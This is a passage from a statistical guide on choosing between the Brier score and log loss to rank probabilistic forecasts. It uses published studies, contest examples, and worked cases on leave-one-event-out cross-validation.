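Turtel and colleagues then collected five forecasts for each of 965 new questions from each version and from the untrained model. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the questions. The scores below cover all 4,825 forecasts per version. Turtel and colleagues print the log score with a minus sign, so a log loss of 0.5132 here is −0.5132 in their tables.

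| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.5185 |
| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.5132 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.5273 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 |

Only the top two versions change places, so one pair out of 15 is reversed. The Brier-trained version leads by 0.0005 on the Brier score, and the log-trained version leads by 0.0053 on the log loss. The Brier-trained version is better at ranking questions whose answer was yes above those whose answer was no, while the log-trained version has the lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.057.

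The models trained on the other three rewards did not rank first on the scores they were trained on. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third on their own score, and the Beta(8,8) model came fifth of six on its own, ahead of only the untrained model.

The reversal also depends on how the five forecasts enter the score:

| Forecast scored | Best Brier score | Best log loss | Reversed pairs out of 15 |
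|---|---|---|---|
| All five, separately | Brier-trained | Log-trained | 1 |
| Median of the five | Brier-trained | Brier-trained | 0 |
| One forecast per question | Beta(2,8)-trained | Beta(2,8)-trained | 3 |

With the median, the Brier-trained version leads by 0.0017 on the Brier score and 0.0021 on the log loss, and both scores put all six rows in the same order. Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that splits forecast errors into bias, lack of information and noise, and estimated that the log-trained version had the least noise of the five trained versions. The Brier-trained version therefore had more to gain from a median, which improved its log loss by 0.0156, compared with 0.0082 for the log-trained version.

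With one forecast per question, two of the three reversals involve near-ties. Both come from the spherical-trained version, which ranks second on the Brier score and fourth on the log loss, and the top four versions are within 0.0012 of each other on the Brier score. In the third reversal, the Beta(8,8) version beats the untrained model by a wider margin on the Brier score, 0.1732 to 0.1867, but has the worse log loss, 0.5606 to 0.5583. Its reward gave almost no weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, which the log loss weights most, so training did little to discourage overconfident forecasts there.

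A further experiment shows how easily chance can change these models' results. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times each for the log reward and the Brier reward, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

| Training run | Brier score | Rank | Log loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, seed 3 | 0.1635 | 1 | 0.5195 | 4 |
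| Log reward, seed 1 | 0.1638 | 2 | 0.5096 | 1 |
| Log reward, seed 2 | 0.1644 | 3 | 0.5099 | 2 |
| Brier reward, seed 2 | 0.1669 | 4 | 0.5268 | 6 |
| Log reward, seed 3 | 0.1670 | 5 | 0.5184 | 3 |
| Brier reward, seed 1 | 0.1682 | 6 | 0.5263 | 5 |

The run with the best Brier score ranks fourth on log loss, and the two scores rank five of the 15 pairs of runs differently. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained runs differ by up to 0.0047, more than nine times the gap between the top two versions in the main experiment.

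Averaged over the three seeds, the log reward does better on both scores, with a Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662 and a log loss of 0.5126 against 0.5242. If we compare each log-trained run with each Brier-trained run, the log-trained run has the better log loss in all nine comparisons, but the better Brier score in only five. Someone choosing between the two rewards would probably call them equal on the Brier score alone, but would choose the log reward on the log loss alone.

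### Wide disagreement among people

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found far more disagreement. Their data came from a website where members of the public forecast world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts between nations. Forecasters chose their own questions, so few of them had answered the same ones. Merkle and Steyvers found ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions:

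| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Log loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.78 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 1.08 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.99 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 8 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 9 | 0.94 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 10 | 0.87 | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.15, and they put 21 of the 45 pairs of forecasters in opposite orders, about as many as two unrelated rankings would. Forecaster 1 ranks third on the Brier score and last on the log loss. Merkle and Steyvers explain that this person tended to state extreme probabilities, and the log loss penalised the wrong ones heavily. Seven of the ten forecasters have a log loss above 0.693, which is worse than answering 50% every time, although most of those seven beat a constant 50% on the Brier score.

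With only 21 questions, a few answers can change a forecaster's place in this ranking. The total log penalty of forecaster 1, who comes last, is about 12.4 higher than that of forecaster 5, who comes first. Three failed forecasts of 99% add 13.8 to the penalty, which is more than that gap.

Merkle and Steyvers also ranked the ten people with a Beta-family score that gives most weight to high thresholds. Its rank correlation with the Brier score was 0.81, much higher than that of the log loss. Forecaster 7 ranked first under this score but sixth under the Brier score. Merkle and Steyvers published artificial forecasts that imitate the real ones. Ehm and colleagues found that in data of this kind one forecaster rarely beats another under every proper scoring rule, so the choice of weights strongly affects the ranking.

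The two scores agreed much better on whether the average forecast beats individual forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers took 624 people who had each forecast at least eight questions and compared each person's forecasts with the average forecast on the same questions. By the Brier score, the average beat 519 people, or 83%. The proportion stayed just above 80% for every symmetric score they tried in the Beta family, including the log loss. With an asymmetric score that gives most weight to low thresholds, the average beat only 333 people, or 53%.

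Merkle and Steyvers attribute the change in ranking to the kind of error the average forecast made. Most questions asked whether something would change, and the average was good at predicting that nothing would. When a change did happen, the average had often given it a low probability, which the lopsided score penalizes heavily. Individuals predicted change more often and avoided some of those penalties.

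From these tests, Merkle and Steyvers advise first choosing how to balance high and low thresholds, since other features of the score usually matter less. But that rule is not enough on its own, because the Brier score and the log loss both weight high and low thresholds equally, and their rankings of the ten forecasters were still almost unrelated. Merkle and Steyvers accept that balanced scores will sometimes lead to different conclusions, and suggest testing several scores on artificial data that resemble the forecasts of interest.

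### Rare outcomes

Scores can also disagree widely when the outcome is rare, even if no forecast fails. Serafini and colleagues simulated a forecasting contest for earthquakes in Italy. They divided the country and its surroundings into 8,993 cells and took an existing five-year forecast as the true probability of at least one earthquake of about magnitude 5 or higher in each cell. They then scored forecasts made by multiplying all the true probabilities by the same factor.

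When all probabilities are small, a forecast of a thousandth of the true probability has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of four times the true probability, but a worse expected log loss. If the true probability is q and the forecast is k times q, the excess Brier score is (k − 1)² q² and the excess log loss is approximately (k − 1 − ln k) q.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score, in units of q² | Excess log loss, in units of q |
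|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of the truth | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Four times the truth | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Five times the truth | 16.0 | 2.4 |

The forecast of four times the true probability has nine times the excess Brier score of the forecast near zero, but just over a quarter of its excess log loss. A forecast that is too low cannot have an excess Brier score above 1 on this scale. Under log loss, a forecast of five times the true probability scores better than any forecast below about 3.5% of the true probability.

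These are expected scores in a simulation with a known truth, so they do not show how often real earthquake models would change places.

### Reversals that nobody reports

Bickel, Merkle and Steyvers, and Turtel and colleagues all set out to compare scoring rules, so a reversal in the rankings was a result worth reporting. Researchers who only want to know which model is best have less reason to look for reversals. If they compute only one of the two scores, readers can't tell whether the other would have ranked the models differently.

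Goller and Heiniger (2022), in *A general framework to quantify the event importance in multi-event contests*, used a design that could measure how often the two scores rank forecasts in opposite order. They calculated how much each match in seven European football leagues mattered to each team's final position, and tested whether that information improved forecasts of a win, a draw or a loss. They compared seven models with betting odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times, each time fitting the models to a random half of the seasons and testing them on the other half.

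Adding the importance of the match improved the log-likelihood of a flexible model based on decision trees enough to beat the betting odds, but only slightly improved that of a simpler model, ordered logit. Goller and Heiniger discuss the log-likelihood in the main text and report the Brier scores in an appendix. With their 1,000 repetitions, they could count how often the two scores disagree about each pair of models, which would be more informative than comparing two average rankings. Some of those disagreements could arise only because football has three possible results.

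Other comparisons use at most one of the two scores. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* ranks its models by log-likelihood and by accuracy on 15 sets of contests, from chess games to dominance fights among hyenas. The differences between those two rankings do not show how the Brier score would rank the models. Allen and Savala's summary of four earlier baseball studies lists only each study's highest accuracy, so it cannot show whether the Brier score and log-likelihood ranked any models differently.

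Selection can bias the evidence in both directions. Studies about scoring rules may overstate how often rankings differ, because an example of disagreement is worth publishing. Ordinary model comparisons may understate it, especially if researchers report the score on which their own model does best. The studies also treat extreme forecasts differently. Turtel and colleagues clipped probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log loss of any forecast at about 6.9, and note that this softens the penalty for overconfidence.

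Publishing the individual forecasts and outcomes would solve most of these problems, because anyone could compute both scores. Merkle and Steyvers's R package *scoring* calculates the Brier score, the log loss and many other members of the Beta family from such data.

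## Choosing which score decides

Model A has the better Brier score and model B the better log loss, so choosing between them requires choosing a score first. Both scores are strictly proper and encourage the accurate probability estimates that Good wanted in 1952, so propriety is no reason to prefer either one. The remaining arguments are about how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

### The case for the log-likelihood

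Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with the likelihood, because the better forecast is the one that gave the higher probability to what happened. MacKay finds it unfair to score the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen. Benedetti (2010) argues in the *Monthly Weather Review* that only the logarithmic score meets three basic requirements, one of which is that the score depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

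This is a good argument when a match can end in a draw, but it doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, because the Brier penalty then also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

The betting argument applies to yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on model A's probabilities, and a bettor splits all their money between the two sides of every match in proportion to model B's probabilities. Each match multiplies the money by B's probability for the actual result divided by A's. Over the hundred invented matches, £100 becomes £876.

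All of the bettor's profit came from the two upsets. Model A gave each a 0.5% chance and model B gave each 4%, so each upset multiplied the bettor's money by eight. The other 98 matches would have reduced £100 to about £14. The log loss is therefore the right score for someone who reinvests everything and can get fair odds on outsiders. Someone who buys a single £1 ticket per match has no compounding gains, and at a price of 63p would do better with model A.

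*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) extends the betting argument to bookmakers. At fair odds, a £1 bet on the winner pays 1/p, so the difference between two bookmakers' log losses is the logarithm of the ratio of their payouts. The geometric mean payout on winning bets would be £1.56 for a bookmaker using model A and £1.53 for one using model B. The paper concludes that the log loss measures both accuracy and profitability, but this calculation assumes that bettors stake the same amount on the winner at both bookmakers. For a £1 bet on an outsider in a lopsided match, model A's bookmaker would pay £200 and model B's £25, so bettors would notice and back the outsider with model A's bookmaker.

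The best-known objection to the Brier score concerns outcomes that a forecaster calls impossible. In Jewson's example, something has a true probability of 10%. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. The table adds two more forecasts and gives the expected penalty of each beyond that of the true 10%:

| Stated probability | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | Infinite |
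| 1% | 0.0081 | 0.1445 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0207 |
| 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0725 |

When an event has a 10% chance of happening, the Brier score gives a better score to a forecast of 0% than to one of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster, because an event it treats as impossible happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast is merely inexact. Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, uses the same example to argue for a score that handles unlikely events better.

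The two scores disagree about the 25% forecast only when the alternative is below about 2.3%. Both prefer 5% to 25%, for example. Jewson also overstates the case by writing that the likelihood favours the 25% forecast in every sample. If the event never happens, the 0% forecast has a perfect likelihood. The chance of that is 35% over 10 matches, but only about one in 38,000 over 100. The 0% forecast would still have the better Brier score after 100 matches about 80% of the time.

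Whether this is a fault depends on who uses the forecast. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0% misleads people who would act on a chance below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads those who would act only on a chance between 10% and 25%. If users' thresholds are spread evenly, 0% misleads fewer people, so the Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly. It ranks them wrongly for people who insure against rare losses, most of whom would act on a chance well below 10%. Jewson admits that his argument rests on intuition and cannot be proved mathematically.

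### The case for the Brier score

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a forecast error depends only on the error's size. Hoessly shows that a forecast ten percentage points from the true probability adds 0.01 to the expected score whether the truth is 10% or 50%, and that the forecast closer to the truth always has the better expected score. The log loss lacks this property, so it can give a better expected score to a forecast of 85% than to one of 94% when the truth is 90%.

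The economist Reinhard Selten based a formal defence of the Brier score on a similar idea in *Experimental Economics* in 1998. He required a score to be neutral between two forecasts, meaning that if one is true, the expected penalty for believing the other should be the same whichever is true. The Brier score meets this requirement because (p − q)² does not change when p and q trade places. The log loss does not, since forecasting 25% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.072 to the expected loss, while forecasting 10% when it is 25% adds 0.092. Selten also objected that the log score gives too much weight to small differences between tiny probabilities.

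A defender of the log loss can reply that the two mistakes have different consequences. Someone who gives 10% to an impossible event takes some needless precautions, while someone who gives 0% to an event with a 10% chance takes none and may be ruined. Neutrality requires a score to penalize both mistakes equally. Equal penalties for equal errors are also less attractive near the ends of the scale, where a forecast of 5% instead of 0.1% makes an event seem fifty times as likely, while a forecast of 55% instead of 50% barely changes anyone's plans.

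The Brier score's upper limit is a more practical advantage. In Madeka's account of the 2016 American presidential election, Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton, who lost, a 70% chance of winning, and Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave her more than 99.999%. Taken as 99.999%, Wang's forecast gets a Brier score of 1.00 and a log loss of 11.5, against 0.49 and 1.2 for Silver's. If both gave the same probabilities to the favourites in later elections, and every favourite won, Wang would overtake Silver after six elections on the Brier score and after 29 on the log loss. A forecaster who gave Clinton exactly 100% would never recover on the log loss, and Madeka notes that this hurt the Princeton forecasts. Madeka considers the log score too sensitive to unlikely events and the Brier score not sensitive enough.

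The limit also protects a model from clerical errors. Suppose someone entered one of the favourites' 48 wins in lopsided matches as a loss:

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, correct results | 0.1398 | 0.1405 | A by 0.0006 |
| Brier score, one wrong entry | 0.1497 | 0.1497 | B by 0.00006 |
| Log loss, correct results | 0.4449 | 0.4232 | B by 0.0217 |
| Log loss, one wrong entry | 0.4978 | 0.4550 | B by 0.0429 |

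The wrong entry doubles B's lead on the log loss. If model A had stated 100% for that match, its log loss would have become infinite, while its Brier score would have risen by only 0.01. But the wrong entry also reverses the Brier score's ranking of A and B, because their scores were so close.

Forecasters can also protect themselves from very large log losses by allowing for errors in the records. If one result in 200 is recorded wrongly, nobody should give more than 99.5% to any recorded result, and a forecaster who follows that rule can't lose more than 5.3 nats on one match. An organiser who wants to use the log loss can avoid arguments about clipping by announcing probability limits beforehand. Clipping causes trouble mainly when software does it afterwards and nobody reports it.

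### Scoring by the users' thresholds

A third option is to weight the thresholds by the decisions people will make with the forecast. Jewson accepts this for users who can describe their decision in advance, and says they should compare forecasts by the results of acting on them. In Jewson's view, only people who do not yet know their decisions need a general score.

For example, a syndicate that buys tickets only at prices between 50p and 80p could use the Brier score's weights inside that range and zero outside it. Model A would score better by 0.00125, because model B's users overpay for close matches and the models lead to the same purchases elsewhere in the range. An insurer whose prices all lie between 90p and 99.5p would choose model B.

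A score like the syndicate's is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 85% from 99%. It would therefore be a poor score for training a model that other people will use. It also needs an agreed list of thresholds, and an analyst who chooses the thresholds after seeing the results can often find a list that favours the model they prefer.

Such scores can also be noisy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them on sport. Besides the Brier score, it reported what each model would have earned by betting $1 on every yes-or-no contract, on whichever side was underpriced according to its forecast. This amounts to scoring each forecast at a single threshold, the market price.

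| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has a worse Brier score than Grok 4 but a higher return. But its return is so uncertain that its 95% interval overlaps that of every other row. None of these forecasters broke even.

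### What forecasting platforms use

Yang and colleagues chose the Brier score for Prophet Arena, their public ranking, describing it as one of the most popular proper scoring rules. They point out that, unlike accuracy, it distinguishes a 60% forecast from a 100% forecast when the true probability is 60%, with expected scores of 0.24 and 0.40. The log loss would also distinguish them, with expected values of 0.673 and infinity. Because no single score measures everything, Prophet Arena also reports calibration error and market return.

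ForecastBench also uses the Brier score, in the form of the Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench adjusts the index for question difficulty.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast world events, uses the logarithmic score. In an essay on its scoring system, Metaculus explains that log scores are more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and that one of its main goals is to forecast unlikely but consequential events.

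To avoid infinite penalties, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Its Baseline score is 0 for a 50% forecast and would be 100 for a perfect one, and the limits keep it from falling below −897. The FAQ warns that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 nats if the forecast is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong. The move improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 99.6%. Under the Brier score the threshold is nearly the same, 99.45%, but being wrong at 99.9% adds only 0.018 more to the penalty than being wrong at 99%, so a forecaster has little reason to spend time on the difference between one chance in 100 and one in 1,000.

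Since 2014, Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, has run an annual contest to forecast March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and it has used both scores. In 2018 its partner Google Cloud announced that log loss would decide the contest, and *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* lists the log losses that earned medals from 2019 to 2022. Kaggle switched to the Brier score in 2023, according to *Model Deep Dive* (a contestant's log) and *The Competition* (a set of course notes). The 2024 contest had a different format. qrytics' *Kaggle Competition*, a guide to the 2026 contest, again names the Brier score as the contest's metric.

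The medal scores also show how much difficulty varies between tournaments. Gold in the men's contest required a log loss of 0.438 in 2019 and 0.585 in 2022. The women's tournament was easier to forecast every year, with gold scores between 0.340 and 0.413.

### Why winner-takes-all contests reward exaggeration

Both scores encourage honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that organisers prefer a single large prize because it is more enticing than small payments to everyone, and that such a prize encourages forecasters to take big risks.

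Suppose 20 contestants all submit the same honest forecasts and share the prize, so each expects 5% of it. One of them changes a single forecast from 60% to 100%. If that side wins, which happens 60% of the time, the contestant finishes first alone. Otherwise, the contestant finishes last and wins nothing, so the expected share rises from 5% to 60%. This works equally well under the Brier score and the log loss, because the size of the penalty doesn't matter to a contestant who cares only about first place.

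In a real contest the forecasts differ, so the gain is smaller. StatsByLopez's *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, by one of the two statisticians who won Kaggle's first March Madness contest, estimates that giving 100% to one first-round upset would have raised their chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. Raising the forecast for a winning outsider from 5% to 100% improves the mean log loss over the tournament's 63 scored games by 0.048, twice the gap between gold and bronze in 2019.

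Some Kaggle contestants have chosen forecasts to improve their chances of winning rather than to match their own estimates. In 2014, someone entered the same forecasts under several names, with a different upset in each, and one of those upsets happened. Kaggle disqualified that person, which moved the eventual winners into first place. Contestants could submit two sets of forecasts, so the 2014 winners later began submitting the same model twice, with a different finalist certain to win the final in each. They estimated that this roughly doubled their chances. A team called BAYZ, which picked upsets, came third in 2016 but was on course to finish in the bottom 15 two years later. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled the other contestants' submissions as well as the games and chose the forecasts most likely to beat them.

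The switch to the Brier score limits the damage from a failed gamble but keeps the incentive to gamble. Giving 100% to a team with a 5% chance of winning improves the mean Brier score by 0.014 if the team wins and worsens it by 0.016 if it loses. The course notes for the 2023 contest include code for students who want to gamble by forecasting that one team is certain to win.

A single contest is weak evidence of skill. Habibi, Fazelinia and Annamoradnejad (2020), in *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks*, ran the 2019 winner's published code on earlier tournaments. That model would have come 349th of 934 in 2018 and 88th of 441 in 2017. The 2019 runner-up would have had a log loss of 1.41 in 2017, about twice that of a coin flip. Skill is easier to see over several contests. One entrant, described in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, finished in the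 top 10% in five of nine contests. An average contestant would do that in fewer than one in a thousand runs of nine contests.

Metaculus spreads its tournament prizes more widely. It adds up how far each forecaster's log scores beat everyone else's and, if the total is positive, pays in proportion to its square. Squaring still favours risk, since a certain total of 10 earns 100 units while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. The advantage of taking risks fades with more questions, because the square of a good forecaster's expected total grows faster than the total's variance. For this reason, Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are many independent questions.

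Organisers can also make a proper score improper by averaging it badly. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of losing on each of two days, and forecasters say each day whether it will lose at least once. The honest forecasts are 19% on the first day and, if the team has not yet lost, 10% on the second. A defeat on the first day closes the question. If the organiser averages each forecaster's score only over the days when the question was open, the first-day forecast makes up the whole score after a first-day defeat but only half of it otherwise. The best first-day forecast is then 26% under either score. Metaculus prevents this by including the remaining days in the average with a score of 0, which makes 19% the best forecast again. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a Brier score weighted by participation can also reward forecasters for moving accurate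 probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

### A procedure for choosing

The analyst should settle the following points before seeing any results:

1. **The deciding score.** If the users' thresholds are known, use a score weighted towards them. If the users are unknown and chances below 10% or above 90% matter to them, use the log loss. If the results contain clerical errors, or forecasters may state 0% and 100%, use the Brier score. When nearly all forecasts are between 20% and 80%, either will do.
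2. **The limits.** If the log loss decides, announce the lowest and highest permitted probabilities, such as 0.1% and 99.9%, and apply them to every model.
3. **The matches.** All models must forecast the same ones, and the rule for averaging must not depend on the results.
4. **The reward.** If there is a prize, pay in proportion to the score.

Afterwards, the analyst should report both scores, the base-rate forecaster's scores on the same matches and the number of forecasts that the limits changed.

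If the two scores conflict, the announced score decides the ranking, and the analyst should report that the other score reverses it. The analyst can then look for the matches that cause the conflict. If all the forecasts are between 20% and 80%, the models are close and the analyst should call them equal for most purposes. If a few near-certain forecasts cause the conflict, the analyst should list them, check that the results are correct and see whether recalibration on other matches removes the difference.

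Suppose the analyst had chosen the log loss for the invented data, with forecasts limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. No forecast falls outside those limits, so model B would win, and the analyst would report that the Brier score reverses the ranking because of the two upsets. Since recalibration on the earlier season makes the two models identical, the analyst should use either model B's original probabilities or either model's recalibrated ones.

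## Predicting each event from the others: leave-one-event-out cross-validation

The probabilities of models A, B and C were set before the first match, but most real models learn theirs from past results. In leave-one-event-out cross-validation, the analyst fits the model on all events but one, forecasts the matches of the remaining event, and repeats this for every event. Every match then has a forecast from a model fitted without any results from that match's event.

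### Why scores on the fitting data flatter flexible models

Suppose that favourites in close matches win with probability q, and a modeller who does not know q uses the win rate in m past matches as the forecast. That win rate misses q by chance, and the average squared miss is q(1 − q)/m. The miss makes the forecast fit the m past matches better than q itself would, because the modeller calculated it from their results. It makes forecasts of new matches worse by the same amount. The expected Brier scores are

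on the m fitted matches: q(1 − q)(1 − 1/m)

on a new match: q(1 − q)(1 + 1/m)

The gap is small when m is large, but a flexible model may divide the same matches into many small groups. Suppose 50 close matches took place at ten venues, five at each, and the favourite's true chance was 60% everywhere. The modeller could use one win rate for all 50 matches or a separate one for each venue:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score on the 50 fitted matches | Expected Brier score on new matches |
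|---|---|---|
| The true 60% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| One win rate for all matches | 0.235 | 0.245 |
| One win rate per venue | 0.192 | 0.288 |

The venue model scores best on the matches used to fit it and worst on new ones, where forecasting 50% for every match would score better. Its log loss on new matches could easily be infinite, because there is a 60% chance that the favourites won all five matches or lost all five at one or more of the ten venues. The model would then forecast 100% or 0% for new matches at that venue.

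The same thing happens in ordinary regression. In *cv*, which describes an R package for cross-validation, Fox and Monette (2026) predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars from their horsepower, using ten curves of increasing flexibility. Squared error on the fitting data can never rise as the curve becomes more flexible, but the cross-validated error suggested that the most flexible curves were overfitting. Even for a quadratic curve, the mean squared error was 18.99 on the fitting data and 19.41 on cars left out of the fit.

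### Why random splits leak

The most common form of cross-validation divides the data at random into five or ten parts, called folds, and leaves out one fold at a time. In sport, this puts matches from the same event in both the training and test data. Those matches share players, current form, a playing surface and perhaps a new rule, so fitting the model to some of them gives it information about the others. This is a form of leakage, because a forecaster would not have had that information before the event started.

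Fox and Monette show the size of the effect with the mathematics scores of 7,185 students in 160 American high schools. The mean squared error was 37.4 when they left out students at random and 39.2 when they left out whole schools. The lower figure is the right one for predicting the score of another student at one of the 160 schools, and the higher one is right for a student at a new school. Forecasting a tournament before it begins is like predicting scores at a new school.

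How the data are split can also change which model scores better. Fox and Monette simulated 20 patients, each observed five times, whose doctors prescribed higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. Each patient's symptoms improved at higher doses, but patients on high doses had worse symptoms than others. In two of the four simulated data sets, leaving out single observations and leaving out whole patients led to opposite conclusions about whether a simple model should include the dose.

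Leaving out one match at a time has the same weakness as a random split, because other matches from the same tournament stay in the fitting data. Tenni, Zanco and Szczecinski (2025), in *FIVB ranking*, used this method on 1,151 matches between men's national volleyball teams to evaluate the sport's official world ranking. They chose it because it involves no random division and so always gives the same answer. They reported the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results. A volleyball match has six possible scores in sets, so equal probabilities would give 16.7%. Adding home advantage and improving the model's other settings raised the figure for home matches from about 25.8% to about 26.8%. The model might do somewhat worse if it had to forecast a whole tournament in advance.

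### The procedure

1. Set aside every match of one event, along with anything calculated from those matches, such as team ratings updated during the event.
2. Using only the other events, redo every step that learns from data: scaling the inputs, choosing the features, tuning the model's settings and recalibrating its probabilities. If tuning needs its own cross-validation, keep whole events together there too.
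3. Fit the model on the other events, forecast each match of the event set aside, and store the forecasts.
4. Repeat for every event.
5. Score the stored forecasts.

Analysts most often go wrong in the second step, by making a choice on the full data and cross-validating only what comes after it. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 yes-or-no features that are really coin tosses. By luck, about three of them will match the results in at least 35 of 50 close matches. If the analyst cross-validates a model that uses only those three, the model will seem to be right about 70% of the time, because the analyst used the result of every test match to choose the features. Scaling on the full data does less harm, since one event rarely changes an average much, but it is easy to redo without the held-out event.

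Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, also advise repeating every step of developing a model in each fold. Fox and Monette point out that people cannot do this perfectly because they cannot forget what they saw in the full data. They recommend automating as many choices as possible, and admit that their own decision to treat a car's model year as categorical could count as cheating because they made it after looking at the data.

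The resulting score measures how well the whole model-building procedure works. To forecast future matches, the analyst runs the procedure once more on all the events. The final model is usually slightly better than any of those tested because it has more data.

### Two published examples

nflfastR is a software package for analysing American football. One of its models estimates, before each play, the chance that the team with the ball will win the game. All plays in a game share one final result, so a random split of plays would let a flexible model learn the result of a game from some of its plays and use it to forecast the others. Baldwin (2021), in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models*, avoided this by leaving out each of the 20 seasons from 2000 to 2019 in turn and fitting the model on the other 19.

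Baldwin sorted the held-out forecasts into bins five percentage points wide and compared them with the actual win rates. The average gap was 0.0055, about half a percentage point, versus 0.0397 for the older package nflscrapR. A second version of the model also uses the point spread, the bookmakers' forecast of the winning margin. In cross-validation, it reduced the log loss from 0.52 to 0.44 and the share of wrong picks from 27% to 23%. Its average calibration gap was slightly larger, at 0.0066, so the improvement came from better resolution.

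Even this careful design lets a little information about the test season leak into the model. The published code uses the same tuning values in all 20 folds, so if Baldwin chose them using all 20 seasons, each test season had some influence on them. A related model for completed passes starts from the completion rate of the whole data set, including the season left out. With hundreds of thousands of plays, neither leak can matter much, but similar leaks could matter in a data set of five events with 20 matches each.

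*The life and death of football team runs* forecasts whether a team's collective movement in one direction will end within the next second. It has 47 folds, one for each match date, and 15 of them contain two matches because both clubs studied played that day. One version of the model uses "order", a measure of how closely the players' directions agree. The cut-offs between low, medium and high order come from the other 46 dates and apply unchanged to the date left out.

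The study pooled the held-out forecasts for 355,330 one-second intervals. The calibration slope in the table is b from logistic recalibration. It is 1 for well-calibrated forecasts and below 1 for overconfident ones.

| What the model uses | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the movement has lasted | 0.471 | 0.148 | 0.81 |
| The same, and the players' order | 0.466 | 0.148 | 0.90 |
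| The same, and a higher chance of ending after about 20 seconds | 0.464 | 0.147 | 0.99 |

The movement ended in 19.6% of the intervals, so a forecast of 19.6% for every interval would have had a log loss of 0.495 and a Brier score of 0.158. The simplest model provides most of the gain over that baseline, and the additions mainly improve the log loss and calibration.

### Refitting models C and D on the hundred matches

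Model C gives every favourite the same probability. If its modeller had set that probability to 78%, the base rate of the hundred matches, the same matches would have been used to fit and test the model. In leave-one-event-out cross-validation, the modeller has to predict each event using the base rate of the other four.

We can now add model D, which forecasts each match with the favourites' win rate in matches of the same type, close or lopsided, in the other events. The forecasts are:

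| Event left out | Model C | Model D, close matches | Model D, lopsided matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of events 1 to 4 | 62 of 80 = 77.5% | 24 of 40 = 60% | 38 of 40 = 95% |
| Event 5 | 64 of 80 = 80% | 24 of 40 = 60% | 40 of 40 = 100% |

Both models give their highest forecasts to event 5, the event with the most upsets, because their training data excludes those upsets. Model D gives every lopsided favourite in event 5 a 100% chance of winning, and two of them lose, so its log loss is infinite.

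Clipping would hide the problem, but a better remedy is to change the model. If the modeller adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each count, as with the baseball forecasts of 100%, model D's forecasts for lopsided matches become 39 of 42, or 92.9%, for events 1 to 4 and 41 of 42, or 97.6%, for event 5. Its forecast for close matches becomes 25 of 42, or 59.5%. The next table compares the scores with those the models would have had if the modeller had fitted them to all hundred matches and scored them on the same matches:

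| | Brier score, same matches | Brier score, event left out | Log loss, same matches | Log loss, event left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.1716 | 0.1725 | 0.5269 | 0.5296 |
| Model D | 0.1392 | 0.1410 | 0.4205 | Infinite |
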